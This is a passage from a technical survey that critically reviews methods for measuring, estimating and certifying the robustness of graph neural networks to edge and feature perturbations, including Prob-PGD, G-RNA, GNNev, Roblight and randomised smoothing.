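Zhang and colleagues test their measure with an attack based on it, Prob-PGD, which looks for the set of edges to flip that maximises $\langle K,E^\top E\rangle$. Trying every set would take too long, so Prob-PGD lets each edge change by a fraction, follows the gradient, and then flips the edges with the largest values. They compare it with random changes and with Wst-PGD, which searches the same way but maximises the worst case over all signals of length 1. None of the three uses labels.

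Each method altered 20 edges in six kinds of graph, most of them synthetic. Prob-PGD caused the largest changes overall in the output of both an adjacency and a Laplacian filter, and the largest changes at every layer of five-layer GCNs with random weights. Its lead narrowed with depth, which would be expected if the feature distribution matters most at the first layer. Zhang and colleagues also mention oversmoothing, the tendency of deep GCNs to give all nodes similar vectors, as a possible explanation.

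They then attacked trained two-layer models. Each pair in the table gives the Frobenius norm of the change in the output and the accuracy after the attack, averaged over ten models. The GIN is simplified, with a single weight matrix per layer in place of the MLP.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0% | 2.24; 73.2% | 1.95; 69.2% | 3.09; 42.9% |
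| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9% | 28.6; 70.5% | 37.5; 76.3% | 96.3; 76.6% |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3% | 15.3; 49.6% | 11.5; 52.6% | 17.9; 44.3% |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 56.8% | 81.3; 45.8% | 264.9; 39.8% | 297.9; 36.8% |
| Cora, GCN | 80.1% | 93; 78.3% | 97; 78.5% | 106; 77.9% |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9% | 974; 71.8% | 16,901; 73.8% | 43,565; 56.7% |

Prob-PGD produced the largest change in every row. On the two graph classification datasets, Wst-PGD changed the GCN's output less than random edits did, because it searched for edges that would be harmful to some possible signal, and the real features were nothing like that signal. This is good evidence that a useful measure should take the features into account.

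The table also shows, however, that a larger change in output doesn't always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On Cora, Wst-PGD moved the GIN's output 17 times as far as random edits did but reduced its accuracy less. On MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved the GIN's output more than three times as far as random edits did and again reduced its accuracy less. A large change does no damage if it raises the score of the correct class, but squaring the changes before averaging them hides whether that score rose or fell.

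The budgets were also substantial. On Cora, 1,000 edge changes equal 18% of the number of edges in the graph. For MUTAG and ENZYMES, the main text describes the budget as 5% of the edges, but the appendix defines it as 5% of $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. The appendix's definition allows 16 changes to a molecule with 18 atoms, which may have as few as 17 bonds.

A larger average change in a linear filter's output does not always mean a larger change in the output of a single-layer model with a nonlinear activation, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it does to justify using the filter's objective against such models. Suppose four nodes have no edges, two with the feature $-2$ and two with the feature $1$, and the model applies $\max(0,\cdot)$ after the adjacency filter. Joining the two negative nodes produces a squared change of 8 in the filter's output and none in the model's,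 while joining the two positive nodes produces a squared change of 2 in both. Prob-PGD is therefore a heuristic when the model has a nonlinear activation, though the experiments show that it can be effective.

### Averaging over data samples

Robust generalisation bounds average over data samples, and they limit error instead of divergence. For each labelled input, they take the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. They then bound the average of this loss on new inputs by its average on the training inputs plus a term that usually shrinks as the training set grows. Because the loss compares each prediction with the true label, a model with zero divergence can still have a high robust error. If a perturbation changes a predicted label, either the old label or the new one is wrong, so a robust error of at most 15% means that allowed perturbations can change the predicted labels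 of at most 15% of inputs on average. But this doesn't identify those inputs or limit how far any of the scores can move. The standard versions also assume independent samples, which is reasonable for separate molecules but not for linked documents in a single graph such as Cora.

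## Estimates from sampling and querying a model

We can also estimate a GNN's robustness by changing its input many times and recording how its output changes. This requires no theorem about the architecture and often no access to the weights, so the same procedure can work on a GCN, a GAT or a commercial model that we can only query online. But the result depends heavily on which input changes we try.

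### Drawing random perturbations

Abbahaddou and colleagues propose an algorithm of this kind to estimate expected vulnerability. Given a budget $\rho$ and a threshold $\tau$, it works as follows:

1. Take a graph from the dataset and run the model on it.
2. Draw a random matrix $Z$ within the budget, add it to the feature matrix $X$, and run the model again.
3. Count the draw if the output has moved by more than $\tau$.
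4. Do this $s$ times for each of $m$ graphs and divide the count by $ms$.

The result estimates $V_{\text{avg}}$, the version of expected vulnerability that averages over perturbations. The same idea works for edges, but the paper gives a sampler only for features. It measures $Z$ by the length of its longest row, so every node's features can move by up to $\rho$ at the same time.

To draw $Z$ uniformly, the algorithm first picks the length $r$ of the longest row and then a matrix that has exactly this length. The first step needs the right probability for each $r$, which we can derive directly. With $K$ features, one row is a point in a $K$-dimensional ball of radius $\rho$. Volume in $K$ dimensions grows as the $K$th power of the radius, so a uniformly drawn row is shorter than $r$ with probability $(r/\rho)^K$. The longest of $n$ independent rows is shorter than $r$ only if all of them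 are, which has probability $(r/\rho)^{nK}$. Differentiating gives the density:

$$p(r) = \frac{nK}{\rho}\Big(\frac{r}{\rho}\Big)^{nK-1}, \qquad\text{whereas the paper has}\qquad p(r)=\frac{K}{\rho}\Big(\frac{r}{\rho}\Big)^{K-1}.$$

The published formula is correct only for a graph with one node. The density depends on how much volume lies at each length, and as the number of nodes $n$ grows, more of that volume lies at greater lengths. The proof misses this effect because it relies only on the fact that a matrix whose longest row has length $r$ exists exactly when a vector of length $r$ exists. Abbahaddou repeats the formula and proof in a later thesis.

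On Cora the mistake hardly matters, because almost every draw uses nearly the whole budget under either density. With 1,433 features, the probability that the longest row is shorter than 99% of the budget is $0.99^{1433}$, or about 0.6 in a million, under the published density. The correct exponent is about 3.9 million, which makes the probability effectively zero. The difference is large for graphs with few features. For 30 nodes with one feature each, half of the draws fall below half the budget under the published density, but fewer than one in a billion do under the correct one.

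The sampler also gets the directions slightly wrong. The experiments measure rows by Euclidean length, and the algorithm splits each row's squared length among the features by cutting an interval at random points. With two features, this puts 6% of the rows within 10 degrees of an axis, compared with 22% under a uniform distribution of directions, so changes that fall mostly on one feature are too rare. Drawing normal random numbers and rescaling them to the right length would fix this.

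The size of the budget is a more serious concern. The main experiments use $\rho=10$ on normalised features, but the paper doesn't specify the normalisation method. If no row is longer than 1, as with common methods, almost every draw adds noise at least ten times as long as the document's own features, which is closer to replacing the features than to perturbing them.

### What a hundred draws can show

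The experiments use 100 draws per graph. For a single graph such as Cora, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{avg}}(1-V_{\text{avg}})}{s}},$$

which is at most 5 percentage points for $s=100$. An estimate of 50% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. If none of the 100 draws exceeds the threshold, we can be 95% confident that the true value is below 3%. With 10,000 draws, these figures fall to 1 point and 0.03%.

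Draws from the same graph are not independent evidence about a collection of graphs. PROTEINS has 1,113 graphs, so 100 draws per graph require 111,300 runs of the model. But if some graphs exceed the threshold on every draw and the others never do, the standard error can still be 1.5 points, the same as with one draw per graph.

Abbahaddou and colleagues repeated the estimate for Cora ten times at each sample size and found that its variance was almost constant from 40 draws onwards. Sampling error would have kept shrinking with more draws, so this suggests that there was little of it to begin with. The high dimension of the noise may explain why. If a model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and each row of noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 10 in 1,433 dimensions, the distance that the output moves has a standard deviation of at most about 0.26. The paper divides this distance by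 $2\sqrt n$, which is 104 for Cora, so the standard deviation becomes at most 0.0025. As the threshold rises, the estimate therefore drops from nearly one to nearly zero within a narrow band. The whole curve then contains little more information than the average change in the output, which would be easier to report.

The same property explains how uniform sampling can miss harmful perturbations. Suppose a document's label depends on a weighted sum of its features and changes once the sum falls by half the maximum the budget allows. An attacker who knows the weights can change the label with half the budget by moving the features directly against them. The harmful perturbations fill one end of the 1,433-dimensional ball, and that end fits inside a smaller ball with 0.866 times the radius. They therefore take up less than $0.866^{1433}$ of the original ball's volume, or about $10^{-89}$, so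 no feasible number of draws would find one.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also calculate how many draws it takes to have a 95% chance of hitting any given smaller ball of radius $r$ within the budget. For one node with $K$ features, this requires

$$s \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\big(1-(r/\rho)^K\big)}.$$

On Cora, a ball with half the radius would need roughly $10^{432}$ draws. With 100 draws, the smaller ball needs a radius of at least 99.75% of the budget. The estimate of $V_{\text{avg}}$ can still be accurate, because estimating an average doesn't require covering the space.

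Uniform sampling has a different bias when edges change. Only 0.15% of the possible single-edge changes in Cora are deletions, since most pairs of documents have no link to delete. A random change has a 1 in 1,354 chance of adding or deleting a link to a given document, so there is only a 7% chance that any of 100 single-change samples does so. A better estimate for a particular kind of noise would sample changes with the same probabilities as that noise. For example, if links go missing more often than false ones appear, the sampler should mostly delete edges.

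In the published experiments, GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv, which agrees with its high accuracy under feature attacks. In graph classification, the estimates for GCORN and two other models were nearly identical on all three datasets. But under PGD, GCORN was 7 to 9 points more accurate than a plain GCN on the same datasets, so at these settings the estimates can evidently fail to reflect differences that appear under attack.

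### A score for choosing architectures

An estimate of robustness doesn't need to be precise if it is used to pick the better of two models. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks* (Xie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses one for this purpose in neural architecture search, which automates the design of a network by trying many combinations of components. Its method, G-RNA, chooses among aggregation methods, connections between layers, and defences that remove or down-weight suspicious edges. G-RNA rates each candidate network by its validation accuracy plus $\lambda R$, where $R$ is the robustness score and $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts.

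To compute the score, G-RNA perturbs the graph $T$ times and averages the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after:

$$R = -\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{KL}\big(f(A)_i\,\|\,f(A'_t)_i\big).$$

$N$ is the number of nodes, and $f(A)_i$ is the vector of probabilities for node $i$. Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. The search uses five graphs with 5% of the edges changed at random. Producing these graphs takes little compute and doesn't require guessing what an attacker will do.

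Xie and colleagues checked the score on 300 randomly chosen architectures. They measured how much accuracy each lost on Cora when Mettack changed 5% of the edges, and averaged the losses within intervals of the score. Architectures with low scores lost up to about 10%, and those with high scores about 3.5%. The score can therefore separate groups of more and less robust architectures, but the averages don't show how much the losses varied within each interval, so we can't tell how often the score would pick the better of two similar candidates.

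Comparing results with and without the score gives stronger evidence that the score is useful. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on graphs in which Mettack had changed 25% of the edges.

| Dataset | GCN | Search without the score | Search with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 43.8% | 41.2% | 67.2% |
| CiteSeer | 40.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| PubMed | 73.7% | 73.6% | 85.8% |

The search did about as well as a plain GCN without the score. When it used the score, its accuracy on the unaltered graph was at most 1.3 points lower on these datasets, and slightly higher on PubMed. This is impressive because the score uses only random changes and fixed weights, while Mettack is a poisoning attack.

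One reason for the success may be that the first layer of the winning architectures removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, as it does on all five datasets for which Xie and colleagues list the results. Random changes to a sparse graph mostly add edges between unrelated nodes, and this layer removes such edges. The score may therefore reflect the presence of a useful filter more than robustness in general. But the filter doesn't fully explain the success, because GCN-Jaccard, an older defence based on the same principle, reached only 56.1% on Cora in the same test.

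The test on 300 architectures also covers only one dataset, one attack and one budget. Mettack chooses its changes by attacking a two-layer GCN, and the aggregation weights of a GCN were the most fragile option in the search. Xie and colleagues think this may be because the attack was designed on a GCN. If so, some architectures may have had small losses only because they were unlike the model that Mettack attacked. An attack designed on a GAT might rank the 300 architectures differently. Xie and colleagues also define a version of the score for feature attacks but leave testing it to future work.

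A more basic limitation is that the score depends on how confident a model is. Suppose a perturbation moves the scores for two classes from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$. The KL divergence is 1.52. Dividing all the model's scores by ten reduces the divergence to 0.020, but the predicted labels stay the same both before and after the perturbation. The less confident model therefore looks 76 times better by this measure, although it makes the same mistakes. Averaging over nodes can also hide label changes. If 1% of the nodes change label with a divergence of 1.52 and the rest don't change at all, the average is 0.015. This is better than the average for a model whose nodes all have a divergence of 0.020 and keep their labels.

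Constant predictions get a perfect score even though they are useless, so the weight $\lambda$ also matters. On Cora, a weight of 0.5 produced stable models with poor accuracy, while models trained with a weight of 0.01 were accurate but failed under attack. Xie and colleagues chose 0.05 for Cora and PubMed and 0.1 for CiteSeer.

### Probing models of circuits

Measuring robustness is harder for a buyer who can only query a model than for its developer. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026) consider this situation for chip design in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*. They represent a circuit as a graph, with logic gates as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The models' tasks include identifying the type of each gate and detecting hardware trojans, which are malicious additions to a circuit that stay inactive until a rare signal triggers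 them. The researchers ran the models on a cloud service and computed six measures for each model.

The table lists their cut-offs and the average results for a two-layer GCN that checks each gate for trojans. The GCN classified every gate in the unperturbed test data correctly.

| Measure | Robust | Highly vulnerable | Clean gates | Trojan gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm (overall slope of the outputs) | below 1 | above 3 | 0.57 | 2.39 |
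| Local Lipschitz constant (steepest slope) | below 1 | above 3 | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| Hessian curvature (how fast the slope changes) | below 0.1 | above 1 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Margin | above 1 | below 0.1 | 0.86 | 14.44 |
| Robustness radius (smallest change that alters the label) | above 0.5 | below 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Output change under random noise | below 0.1 | above 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.097 |

Compared with clean gates, trojan gates look fragile by Jacobian norm (2.39 against 0.57) but far more robust by margin (14.44 against 0.86). Karn and colleagues interpret the large margin as "brittle overconfidence", although under their own cut-offs, any margin above 1 is robust. By those cut-offs, trojan gates are robust on four measures and intermediate on the other two.

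How far a gate's features can change before its label does depends on both slope and margin, so neither measure is much use alone. If a model's scores change by at most $\ell$ times the change in the features, a label with margin $m$ stays the same for any feature change smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,\ell)$. Assuming that both measures use the scores, the averages in the table give a distance of about 1.1 for clean gates and 4.3 for trojan gates. The trojan gates' larger margin more than makes up for their steeper slope. These distances are only rough estimates, because the slope may be different further from a gate's original features.

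With a budget of 5, PGD changed 84% of the predictions on equal numbers of clean and trojan gates, so at least 68% of the trojan gates must have changed label. A budget of 2 changed half of the predictions. If PGD and the robustness radius use the same distance, these results contradict the radius, which is exactly 20 for every gate in the sample. That value was probably just the limit of the search. When the model classified whole circuits, the radius was zero for all of them, which would mean that the slightest change could alter any label, but 10 of the 14 circuits kept their labels under PGD.

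Karn and colleagues checked each measure against a second calculation based on small changes to the input. For this model, the relative error was 0.1% for the Jacobian norm, 94% for the curvature and 112% for the response to noise. They recommend relying more on measures with small errors. But the check only finds arithmetic errors. The robustness radius, for example, was wrong for most of the gates despite having a relative error of zero.

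The cut-offs are harder to defend. Karn and colleagues cite earlier research on neural networks to support the direction of each measure, for instance that a gentle slope is better than a steep one. They don't derive the numbers or test whether models on either side of a cut-off differ in how often their predictions change. No fixed number could work for all models, because multiplying a model's scores by ten leaves its labels unchanged but multiplies the slope and the margin by ten. Clean gates would then go from robust to highly vulnerable by Jacobian norm, and from intermediate to robust by margin. The cut-offs also conflict on the gate identification task, where all eight types of gate are highly vulnerable by Jacobian norm and radius but robust by margin and response to noise.

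Karn and colleagues also compared five models on that task. GraphSAGE handles a node's own vector separately from its neighbours', and GraphSAINT trains on sampled parts of the graph.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Jacobian norm | Margin | Radius | Predictions changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92.3% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 0.02 | 30.7% |
| GraphSAINT | 96.7% | 30.6 | 8.7 | 1.67 | 35.7% |
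| GAT | 92.2% | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.14 | 38.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 93.1% | 12.1 | 6.3 | 2.55 | 39.6% |
| GIN | 94.4% | 21.5 | 9.9 | 2.45 | 47.3% |

The GCN had the smallest margin and by far the smallest radius, but the attack changed the fewest of its predictions. GraphSAINT had the steepest slope but the second-fewest changed predictions. Dividing the margin by the slope doesn't predict the order either, since it ranks GraphSAINT last. Five models are too few to prove that a measure is useless, but these results don't support choosing a model by any one of these measures.

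When classifying single gates in Trojan detection, the GCN and HW2VEC, an existing model for circuits, had almost the same results on all six measures. Their Jacobian norms were 1.48 and 1.47, and their responses to noise were both 0.060. But PGD changed 84% of the GCN's predictions and 46.5% of HW2VEC's, a difference that a buyer relying on the six measures would have had no reason to expect.

All of these perturbations changed the features but not the edges, which is an odd choice for circuits because a real trojan adds gates and connections. Several of the features describe the structure, such as a gate's number of inputs or neighbours. Changing only the features can produce a gate with 2.7 inputs according to its features and two according to the graph, which is impossible in a real circuit. The results therefore show how the models respond to corrupted data, but are much weaker evidence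 of how they would respond to a redesigned or sabotaged circuit.

PGD also normally needs gradients, which a buyer would have to estimate from queries. For the 26 features of a single gate in the trojan task, this takes 27 queries per step, one for the original input and one for each feature. A single document in Cora would take 1,434 queries per step, and many more if its neighbours' features were included. The result also depends on PGD's settings: with a budget of 12, it changed every prediction with a step size of 2 but only 83% with a step size of 6. The share of predictions PGD changes is therefore a lower bound on the share that could be changed within the budget.

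### Comparing distances between inputs and outputs

CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018 for neural network classifiers, also divides a margin by a slope. As Cheng, Deng and colleagues describe it in *SPADE* (2021), CLEVER samples points around an input and calculates how steeply the predicted class's margin over a rival class changes at each one. It keeps the steepest slope from each batch and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these slopes, because that distribution suits maximum values that have an upper limit. The fitted limit is an estimate of the steepest slope anywhere nearby. Dividing the margin by this slope estimates how far the input can move before the model predicts the rival class instead.

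CLEVER improves on using the slope at a single point because it allows for steeper places that the sample didn't reach. It is still an estimate, and it could overstate the model's robustness if every batch missed a small, steep region. Computing it also requires access to the model's gradients.

SPADE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, needs only a set of inputs and the model's outputs for them. It doesn't perturb anything. It looks for pairs of existing inputs that are close together but have outputs that are far apart. For two inputs $p$ and $q$, the distance mapping distortion is

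$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{d_Y(p,q)}{d_X(p,q)},$$

where $d_X$ is the distance between the inputs and $d_Y$ the distance between their outputs. To measure these distances, SPADE links each input to its nearest neighbours to make one graph, and does the same with the outputs to make another. It then treats every link as an electrical resistor and uses the resistance between two points as their distance. Two points joined by many short routes count as closer than two points joined by only one.

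Checking every pair would take too long for a large dataset. SPADE instead calculates the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$, where $L_X$ and $L_Y$ are the Laplacians of the two graphs and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. This eigenvalue, the SPADE score, is never smaller than the largest distortion. Suppose three inputs form the path 1–2–3 and their outputs form the path 1–3–2. Inputs 1 and 2 are one link apart, but their outputs are two apart, so the largest distortion is 2, and the SPADE score is 2.62.

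Cheng and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on the model's best Lipschitz constant, but this is true only for resistance distances between the inputs in the sample. Their graphs record which points are neighbours but not how far apart they are, so multiplying every output by 1,000 doesn't change the score. That avoids the problem with fixed cut-offs for slopes. But a model whose outputs are almost identical could still get a very bad score if the tiny differences between them are irregular. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on images, more robust models had lower scores.

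Robustness is harder to estimate for a GNN that classifies nodes than for a model that classifies separate images, because the distance between two nodes has to account for both their features and their connections. Abbahaddou and colleagues mention SPADE and CLEVER as possible robustness measures for graph classification but consider them hard to apply to nodes.

*SAGMAN* (2024) adapts the distortion score to GNNs. The score is meaningful only if the inputs and outputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Raw graph data may not, especially when each node has many features. SAGMAN therefore first combines the connections and features into a low-dimensional representation meant to preserve the distances between nodes. It then builds one graph for the inputs and another for the outputs, and compares distances in the two.

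This makes the score usable for nodes but doesn't connect it to a perturbation budget. Two existing nodes can be close in the low-dimensional representation even if turning one into the other would require dozens of edge changes. A large distortion also isn't always a fault, because two papers in Cora may have similar words and links but belong to different subjects, and an accurate model has to predict a different subject for each.

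## Certificates and exact verification

A certificate is a proof that a label stays the same under every perturbation within a budget. Some methods can either find such a proof or produce a perturbation that changes the label. Others can only find proofs, so when they fail, the label may or may not be safe.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes or graphs whose predictions are both correct and certified at a given budget. Computing this share at several budgets gives a curve that starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and never rises as the budget grows.

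Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, certify a protein classifier against edge changes in its training data. On the PROTEINS dataset, its certified accuracy is 74.4% with no changes, 51.8% with five, 26.0% with ten and zero with fifteen. These figures are lower bounds on accuracy under attack, so no attack that changes five edges can push accuracy below 51.8%, but accuracy under the worst such attack could be anywhere between 51.8% and 74.4%.

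### The worst-case margin

For evasion, the most direct approach is to compute the worst-case margin. For a node with predicted class $c$, it is

$$m^* = \min_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\big(\hat z_c-\max_{j\ne c}\hat z_j\big),$$

where $\hat z$ are the scores on the perturbed graph. If $m^*$ is positive, the label is safe. If it is negative, at least one allowed perturbation changes the label.

Finding $m^*$ is easy for a single layer that adds up neighbours. Suppose a document's own features contribute 0.5 to its margin over the only rival class, and its three neighbours contribute 1.4, 0.9 and $-0.6$, giving a margin of 2.2. The worst single deletion removes the neighbour that contributes 1.4 and leaves a margin of 0.8, so the prediction is robust to any one deletion. Also deleting the neighbour that contributes 0.9 lowers the margin to $-0.1$, which changes the prediction.

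The second layer makes the problem much harder. Deleting an edge now also changes the vectors that other neighbours pass on, and ReLU, the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, can block or transmit each change depending on what else has changed. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that deciding whether a harmful perturbation exists is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

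The first certificates for GNNs, from 2019, got around this by solving an easier problem. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann considered GCNs whose binary features an attacker can flip. They replaced each ReLU with a set of linear constraints. If an input $x$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the output $h$ only has to satisfy

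$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le\frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the relaxation lets an input of 0 produce any output from 0 to 0.5, whereas the real output is 0. It also lets features take values between 0 and 1. Minimising the margin under this relaxation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The minimum can't be higher than $m^*$, because the relaxation allows everything that the real network allows and more, so a positive minimum is a certificate. A negative minimum proves nothing by itself, but it suggests a perturbation to try on the real model. If that perturbation changes the label, the prediction is not robust.

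Bojchevski and Günnemann extended certificates to edge changes in the same year, in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*. Their method covers models that first make a prediction from each node's features and then spread the predictions over the graph with PageRank. It computes the worst case exactly if the budget only limits changes at each node. Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem hard again, so they used a relaxation for that case.

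### Exact verification

An exact verifier doesn't relax the problem, so given enough time it always reaches a verdict. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, August 2025) introduces GNNev, an exact verifier for message-passing networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean. The sum case includes a GIN whose MLP has one layer. GNNev doesn't cover the GCN's degree-normalised sum or the GAT's attention.

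GNNev turns the search for a harmful perturbation into a list of constraints. Each edge that the attacker may change gets a variable $p_{uv}$, which is 1 if the edge changes and 0 if it doesn't. The budgets become

$$\sum_{(u,v)}p_{uv}\le\Delta,\qquad \sum_u p_{uv}\le\delta_v\ \text{ for every node }v.$$

Further constraints describe what each layer computes from the edges that remain. The last one requires some rival class to score at least as high as the predicted class. GNNev passes the list to Gurobi, a commercial solver. A solution is a perturbed graph on which the prediction changes or ties, and a proof that there is no solution is a certificate. (As printed, the constraint for the maximum gives an absent neighbour the value 0, which is only correct if no neighbour has a negative value. ReLU guarantees this after the first layer, and word-based features like Cora's guarantee it at the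 first.)

The solver works faster if it is given the range in which each quantity can lie. Suppose a node has one permanent neighbour with a value between 0 and 1, and two removable ones with values of 2 to 3 and 3 to 5. The attacker could also add either or both of two neighbours, with values of $-3$ to 4 and $-2$ to 2. With no budget on edge changes, the mean of the neighbours' values could be anywhere from $-1.67$ to 3.33. With a budget of one change, the range is 0.5 to 3.25. Liu and colleagues show how to find such ranges efficiently and prove that the formulas for the maximum and the mean can't be improved.

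The ranges still widen quickly with depth. For a sum-based model on Cora with one deletion allowed, their average width is 0.58 after the first layer, 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third. The same compounding makes the stability bounds loose, but it only makes an exact verifier slower.

GNNev also builds only as much of the problem as it needs. It starts with the last layer alone and lets the inputs to that layer take any values in their ranges. If no other class can win even then, the prediction is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise it adds earlier layers one at a time, back to the input. This mostly speeds up verifying robust predictions, since non-robust ones always require all the layers.

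Liu and colleagues tested three-layer models with 32 values per node in each hidden layer and allowed 300 seconds per prediction. The table gives their results for sum aggregation when the attacker can only delete edges. Each entry shows how many predictions GNNev resolved, how many of those were robust, and the average time.

| Dataset (predictions) | 1 deletion | 5 deletions | 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
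| Cora (2,708) | 2,708; 2,544; 5.1 s | 2,708; 2,259; 6.9 s | 2,708; 2,251; 7.8 s |
| CiteSeer (3,312) | 3,312; 3,160; 6.1 s | 3,308; 3,010; 9.1 s | 3,295; 2,980; 9.4 s |
| MUTAG (188) | 188; 6; 3.4 s | 148; 4; 57.6 s | 136; 0; 81.9 s |
| ENZYMES (600) | 600; 582; 36.3 s | 152; 43; 85.2 s | 544; 2; 56.8 s |

On Cora, the number of robust predictions hardly changes between 5 and 50 deletions, probably because most documents have few links to delete. ENZYMES is hardest at the intermediate budget of five deletions, where GNNev runs out of time on 448 of the 600 graphs. With 50 deletions, it resolves most cases by finding a harmful perturbation. The average times evidently leave out most of the timeouts at five deletions, because these alone would have raised that average above 200 seconds.

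The counts of robust predictions are too high for every dataset except MUTAG. Liu and colleagues checked each prediction in this experiment against only one other class, the next in numerical order, to match an older verifier, SCIP-MPNN. On Cora, a prediction counted as robust could still change to one of the five classes that weren't checked. MUTAG has only two classes, so the check covers every alternative. Deleting a single edge can change the prediction for 182 of its 188 molecules, although many of the altered graphs wouldn't be valid molecules.

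GNNev was faster than SCIP-MPNN on most predictions. With one deletion on Cora, it took 5.1 seconds on average and SCIP-MPNN took 13.8. GNNev can also check every rival class and handle added edges and changed features, which SCIP-MPNN can't. In a graph of Amazon users for detecting fraud, changing only the recorded length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, could change a mean-based model's prediction for 29.1% of the users tested.

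The number of edges that may change and the size of the neighbourhood around the target limit GNNev more than the size of the whole graph does. Its largest graph, Yelp, has 45,954 nodes, but Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 of them, chosen from those with between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. In the node classification datasets, they allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node. The verdicts are exact for that selection, but a document in Cora could receive a link from any of about 2,700 others, so a "robust" verdict leaves nearly all the links an attacker might add untested.

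Roblight, the verifier that Lu and colleagues introduced two months later, handles the same three aggregation functions without a general-purpose solver. It treats every changeable edge as undecided and calculates the range of each class's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest, the label is safe. (The preprint prints this inequality backwards.) Otherwise, Roblight runs the model on the graph closest to the original that fits the decisions made so far. If the label stays the same, Roblight picks an undecided edge, usually one near the target node, and examines the two cases, changed and unchanged, separately.

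This search can also take exponential time, but each step needs little computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight outperforms GNNev, but point out that Roblight only handles changes to edges and doesn't produce a proof that other software could check. Lu and colleagues describe verification in general as limited to very small GNNs, with about three layers.

When either verifier returns "non-robust", it has found a perturbation that changes the prediction. A timeout doesn't show whether the prediction is robust.

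### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty of analysing a GNN by building a new model from it. Given a graph $G$, it creates many noisy copies, runs the GNN $f$ on each, and returns the label that $f$ predicts most often. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann adapted the method to graphs in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020). Their noise deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$. The two probabilities have to differ because most graphs are sparse. If both were 0.1, the noise would add about 366,000 false edges to Cora and leave fewer than 5,000 real ones.

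The guarantee depends only on how often noisy copies of the graph get the top label. Suppose $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.001$, a document gets the label $c$ on 90% of noisy copies, and an attacker deletes one link. This link appears in a noisy copy with probability 0.4 before the attack and 0.001 after it. The rest of the noisy copy has the same distribution in both cases.

The worst possibility is that the votes for $c$ came mainly from copies with the link, since those have almost disappeared. But such copies can account for at most 0.4 of the 0.9. The other 0.5 must come from copies without the link, which had probability 0.6 before the attack and have probability 0.999 after it. The probability of $c$ is therefore still at least

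$$0.001+0.999\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}\approx0.83.$$

This is more than half, so no other label can overtake $c$. By the same calculation, any label with an original vote probability above 0.70 remains the top label after one deletion.

For $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges, we sort the noisy copies by how much more likely they are under the original graph $G$ than under the attacked graph $\hat G$. If a copy agrees with $\hat G$ on $q$ of the changed edges, this likelihood ratio is

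$$\Big(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\Big)^{q-r_d}\Big(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\Big)^{q-r_a}.$$

The ratio can take only $r_a+r_d+1$ values. In the worst case, the votes for $c$ go to the copies with the highest ratios first, until the probabilities of those copies under the original graph add up to the original vote probability. We then add up the probabilities of the same copies under the attacked graph. At the noise levels above, the certificate requires these vote probabilities.

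| Change to the graph | Vote probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 0.700 |
| 2 deletions | 0.820 |
| 5 deletions | 0.961 |
| 1 addition | 0.833 |
| 1 addition and 1 deletion | 0.899 |
| 2 additions | 0.9986 |

Additions are harder to certify than deletions because the noise is more likely to remove a given link than to add a particular false one. Any given link is missing from 60% of the noisy copies, so the vote includes many predictions made without it. A particular false link appears in only one copy in a thousand, which gives very little evidence of how it would affect the model's prediction. The certificate reports additions and deletions separately because a single budget for all edge changes would hide this difference.

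We can only estimate the vote probability by sampling. If $s$ noisy copies all produce the same label, we can be 99% confident that its probability is at least $0.01^{1/s}$. This bound is 0.9954 for 1,000 copies and 0.9995 for 10,000. Even a unanimous vote over 1,000 copies is not enough to certify two additions. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence for each of Cora's 2,708 documents, an average of up to 27 lower bounds could be too high.

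The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so deploying $f$ on its own to save time gives no guarantee. The smoothed model may also be less accurate, because $f$ has to learn to classify documents in badly damaged graphs. With the noise used here, a copy of Cora would contain roughly 2,200 of its real links and 3,700 false ones.

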